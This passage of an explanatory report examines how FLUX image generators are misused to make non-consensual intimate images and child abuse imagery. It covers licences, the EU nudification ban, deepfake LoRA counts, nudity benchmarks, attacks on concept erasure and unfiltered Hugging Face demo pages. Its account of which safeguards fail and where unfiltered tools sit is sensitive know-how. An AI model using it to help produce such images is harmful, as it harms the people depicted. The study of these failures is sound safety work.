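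In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein under another new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. The announcement named the licence but did not describe its terms, so it does not show whether the filter duty carried over.

The Usage Policy of August 2026 goes further than the old model cards on images of real people. It forbids realistic sexual depictions of a person without their "verified, documented, and informed consent". It also forbids removing C2PA data from images.

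### The EU ban

EU law now partly overlaps with the licences' requirements. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* identifies the new law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

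*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the AI Act's new ban, which makes it illegal to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other prohibition covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

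The ban is narrower for providers, the companies that put a system on the market. It applies to them only if such images are the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). This can still cover an ordinary photo editor. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the prohibition extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps to general-purpose providers. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection.

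The photo-editing company described earlier would have to comply if it sold its service in the EU. Manual review would satisfy its licence but may not satisfy the law, because the system would still generate the image before anybody reviewed it. A poster website built on [schnell] would face the same problem, even though the model's licence requires no safeguards. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts open-source systems from many rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5.

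It is less clear whether the ban covers Black Forest Labs when it only publishes weights, because the prohibitions concern AI systems and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. The company's API and its website for trying out the models fit the definition of a system more easily.

Since 2 December, providers of image generators that were on the EU market before August 2026 have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same deadline. A business that runs its own copy of Kontext [dev] has to add that mark itself.

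The AI Act generally does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The main legal threat to someone who makes abusive images at home with a downloaded model is still their own country's criminal law.

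## How the statements compare with independent evidence

Most of the independent evidence on FLUX.1 concerns what people do with it after downloading it. One academic study counts fine-tuned versions that depict real people, and a journalistic investigation describes how abusers discuss the model in hidden forums. Both predate the Kontext card, so they apply only to the 2024 release. A 2026 study measured how often unmodified copies of [dev] and [schnell] produce nudity on request.

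### Fine-tuned versions that depict real people

The most detailed count of deepfake models comes from Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models and LoRAs, for models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name. They excluded copies of the base models and models with few downloads, and on Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They then read each remaining model's name and description and labelled it a deepfake model if its maker meant it to depict an identifiable person. A character's name also counted if it pointed to the actor who played the part.

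| | Flux | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Built to depict an identifiable person | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7.3%) |
| Sexual purpose evident from the name | 208 (4.8%) | 411 (3.7%) |
| Both of the above | 130 | 127 |
| Civitai downloads of the models that depict real people | 721,705 | 759,049 |

Of the 1,271 Flux models of real people, 97 percent depicted women. Together, the 1,271 models had almost as many downloads on Civitai as the Stable Diffusion models of real people, although Flux had been available for only about five months. The share of Flux LoRAs on Civitai that were models of real people was also growing, and was 44.3 percent in December 2024.

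Flux has the higher percentage on each website, with 35 percent against 11 on Civitai and 14.5 percent against 0.3 on Hugging Face, so the mix of websites does not explain the overall gap between 29 and 7.3 percent. The gap may partly reflect timing. Many of the Stable Diffusion variants date from before LoRAs of real people became so common, while every Flux variant dates from August 2024 or later.

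The number of new Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. Hawkins and colleagues see the release as a turning point. It may have been one, but the timing alone does not prove that the release caused the jump. Their monthly count combines models built on every generator, so it does not show how much of the increase came from models built on Flux.

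For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and instead inferred each model's purpose from what its maker wrote. About a tenth of the Flux models of real people had names that hinted at sexual use, and all of those depicted women who appear in adult content. The others could be used for parody, fan art or NCII. Sexual use is probably more common than the names suggest, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The count also excludes anything people made privately. The paper discloses that during the study Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops competing image generators.

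These findings do not contradict anything on the [dev] card, because Black Forest Labs made no claim there about how hard the model was to misuse. The card forbids only certain depictions of real people, such as nudity without consent, and most of the 1,271 models do not obviously break that rule. A host or developer who looks only at the listing usually cannot tell what a downloader will make.

### Forum posts about child abuse images

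Núcleo's *With AI, Illegal Forums Are Turning Photos of Children Into Abusive Content* (2025) draws on nearly 400 pages of material that journalists working with the Pulitzer Center obtained from anonymous dark web forums. The journalists confirmed that forum members had used pictures of at least 18 real children and teenagers to make abuse imagery. The members used open-weight generators and LoRAs trained on particular children's faces, and they named Flux more often than any other system, including Stable Diffusion.

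This is more direct evidence of abuse than the study of model listings, because the people posting were describing images they had made. It is a weaker measurement, though, because Núcleo does not give the number of posts that mentioned each system or explain how far the 400 pages represent such forums as a whole. Flux was also popular with ordinary users, with more than 2 million downloads from Hugging Face in April 2025 by Núcleo's count. Abusers may have preferred it for the same reasons as everyone else, so the ranking does not show that its safeguards were weaker than its rivals'.

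The article also dates Flux to 2023, a year too early. It calculates how many abuse images a dollar would buy at the company's API prices, but presents no evidence that anyone obtained such an image through the API, which Black Forest Labs can filter.

The journalists asked Black Forest Labs how it monitored this kind of misuse and what it did about LoRAs of real people, especially children. The company did not reply. It had joined the Internet Watch Foundation about two months earlier.

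Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai meant to produce photorealistic images of minors. The two results are compatible, because the researchers looked only at public listings and expected people to trade such material in more restricted places.

### How often the unmodified models produce nudity

*Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) studied whether image models that work in very few steps are less safe than slower ones. Its baseline measurements include [dev] and [schnell] as Black Forest Labs released them. Neither model card contains figures of this kind.

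The test used 1,000 prompts chosen at random from a public collection of sexually explicit requests, with five images generated for each. Two automatic detectors then checked the images. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, while SD-Checker, which came with early versions of Stable Diffusion, compares the whole image with a fixed set of unsafe concepts.

| Model | Images flagged by NudeNet | Prompts with at least one flagged image in five (NudeNet) | Images flagged by SD-Checker | Prompts with at least one flagged image in five (SD-Checker) |
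|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 80.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |

Both FLUX.1 models often produce nudity when users explicitly request it. The later cards don't make clear whether Black Forest Labs filtered sexual images out of the training data for its 2024 generators. If it did, the filtering did not remove this ability.

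On the other hand, FLUX.1 does not produce nudes much more readily than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a slower model of the same generation, so this is probably not why it is popular among people who make models of real women. Hawkins and colleagues attribute its popularity to better image quality and cheaper fine-tuning. That fits these results, although many of the Stable Diffusion variants they counted derive from older versions.

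The two detectors give very different results on the same images. SD-Checker flagged 2.4 times as many images from [dev] as NudeNet did. A company could truthfully report either rate, so a published rate is hard to interpret without the detector's name and its threshold for flagging an image.

The results also show that the formula used earlier for repeated attempts can overestimate the risk. With a failure rate of 25.6 percent, it predicts that [dev] would produce at least one flagged image in five tries for 77 percent of prompts, but the measured figure was 55.7 percent. This is probably because some prompts produce nudity nearly every time and others almost never do. Repeating a prompt that does not work therefore helps an attacker less than the average rate suggests, but the attacker can also change the wording.

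Ziv and Sharif then tested concept erasure, which is further training meant to remove a concept, in this case nudity, from a model. An established method cut the NudeNet rate for [dev] to 5.7 percent but left [schnell] at 17.9 percent. They then designed a method for fast models, which lowered the rate for [schnell] to 4.6 percent with little loss of image quality. The treated model did much worse against prompts that an attacker had optimised to defeat such safeguards. NudeNet flagged 32 percent of its images in one type of attack and 45 percent in another, compared with 85 and 88 percent for the untreated model.

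Black Forest Labs describes broadly similar fine-tuning on the Kontext card but does not name the technique. The experiment with [schnell] makes it plausible that such training greatly reduces the response to plain requests. It also shows that a claim of "very high resilience" depends heavily on the testers' choice of prompts, which the company has not published for Kontext.

### Why a nudity rate is not a rate of NCII or CSAM

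A nudity detector does not identify the person in a picture. A nude of an invented adult raises a model's score, even though the [dev] card does not forbid it. The detector may miss a degrading sexual picture of a real woman who is still partly dressed.

For NCII, a tester also has to check that the person in the uploaded photograph is still recognisable in the result. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that flagging explicit output is not enough, because people also make such images consensually. Even if the person is recognisable, the picture does not show whether they consented.

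For CSAM, the tester has to judge apparent age, which neither detector is designed to do. The law also restricts who may try to generate such images.

Ziv and Sharif's figures provide little evidence about Kontext [dev], because the prompts were text only, while the main danger with an image editor comes from uploaded photographs. A useful test of Kontext would start from photographs of consenting adults or synthetic people and measure how often the output was sexual and the person still recognisable.

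Alice, the security company that tested FLUX models for Black Forest Labs, published a broader benchmark called ViSAFE Bench on 25 November 2026. Alice ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image generators and judged half of the outputs unsafe. It also found that generators with high refusal rates could still produce unsafe images. Alice's summary does not name the generators, so it is unclear whether FLUX was among them, and the overall figure cannot be used as a FLUX failure rate.

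### Filters on public demo pages

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try a model in a browser, usually for free. Each Space's creator decides whether to add a filter.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by the watchdog group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task in June 2026. They used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video, which numbered nearly 500 according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3 percent, or about 15, had code to check their outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

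A Space running [dev] or Kontext [dev] would normally need a filter to meet the non-commercial licence's filter-or-review duty, because it shows each picture as soon as it is ready, which leaves no time for anyone to review it. The 3 percent is not a compliance rate for FLUX, because Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how many of the Spaces used FLUX, some models carry licences with no such duty, and the language model may have misread some of the code. The audit does show that filters are rare when the people who build the demos decide whether to add them.

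It also shows that Black Forest Labs could carry out the random checks mentioned on the Kontext card for Spaces with public code, starting by reading the code, as a small research group did for hundreds of Spaces.

AI Forensics also tested the models behind the nine leading image-editing Spaces. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and plainly asked it to undress her. Seven complied. AI Forensics does not name the nine models in the report or on the project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Kontext [dev] may have been one of the seven, one of the other two, or not tested at all, so this result is not evidence for or against Black Forest Labs.

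The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask such pages to do. The Spaces logged requests for a week and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. About 50 requests targeted a minor.

Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6 percent of the requests, whereas the models of real people on Civitai mostly depicted celebrities and internet personalities. An editor that works from one photograph is suited to targeting someone the user knows, though the researchers could not tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real.

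Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That may be right for Spaces, but it would be a mistake to apply the figure to image editing in general, because people whose requests a filtered service has refused are likely to turn to unfiltered pages like these.

From August 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI used FLUX.1 to generate images in its chatbot, Grok. Here too, what users could make depended on the deployer's rules and filters as well as on the model. An offensive picture from Grok is therefore evidence about xAI's service, and does not show what Black Forest Labs' own API would have blocked.

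### The company's answer and the hosts' record

Black Forest Labs has not published a point-by-point response to these studies. Its fullest statement on misuse is the February 2026 post, which came out before the AI Forensics audit. In it, the company argues that no single measure will stop all misuse but that several layered measures can prevent it from becoming widespread. Besides training, licences and takedown requests, it says it monitors the "open developer community" for abuse and runs an email hotline for reports.

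The argument relies heavily on moderation by other companies. According to the post, further tests of FLUX.2 suggested that "industry-standard moderation practices" by deployers could nearly eliminate the remaining weaknesses. The company also expects websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai to keep improving their removal of LoRAs made for NCII. But if only 3 percent of popular Hugging Face Spaces check their outputs, moderation by deployers is far from standard on one of the main websites where people use open-weight models.

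Civitai, which like Black Forest Labs is funded by Andreessen Horowitz, did not announce a ban on models designed to depict real people until May 2025. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich.

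Many of the models soon reappeared elsewhere. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai users had organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, under generic names that hid their purpose. The report does not say how many used FLUX. The re-uploads show the limits of a takedown request, since anyone who has already downloaded a model can post it again after the host deletes its copy.

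Hugging Face's rules were also open to different readings. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that models made to depict real people probably broke a clause against publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned such models. Both agreed that the policy prohibited sexual content made without consent.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site with openly pornographic names, most of them made for a generator called BigLust rather than for FLUX. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of web addresses, Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not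 ban the most prolific uploaders.

Banning uploaders might achieve more than deleting files one by one. Hawkins and colleagues found that the more than 34,000 "Celebrity" models then on Civitai came from 2,804 people, one of whom had posted 975. They also cite Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, as a sign that hosts can keep such material off their sites when they look for it.

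After the 2026 audit, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards, according to Senator Hassan's letter, which relies on reporting by WIRED. The company also said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan gave it until 20 August to explain the technical obstacles and state how many Spaces it had removed.

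On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether each Space can produce NCII, rather than scanning every image that users make. The host can then act on the Spaces that can produce it. Hugging Face could run such a test on FLUX-based Spaces as easily as on any others, but the method does not cover models that people run on their own computers.
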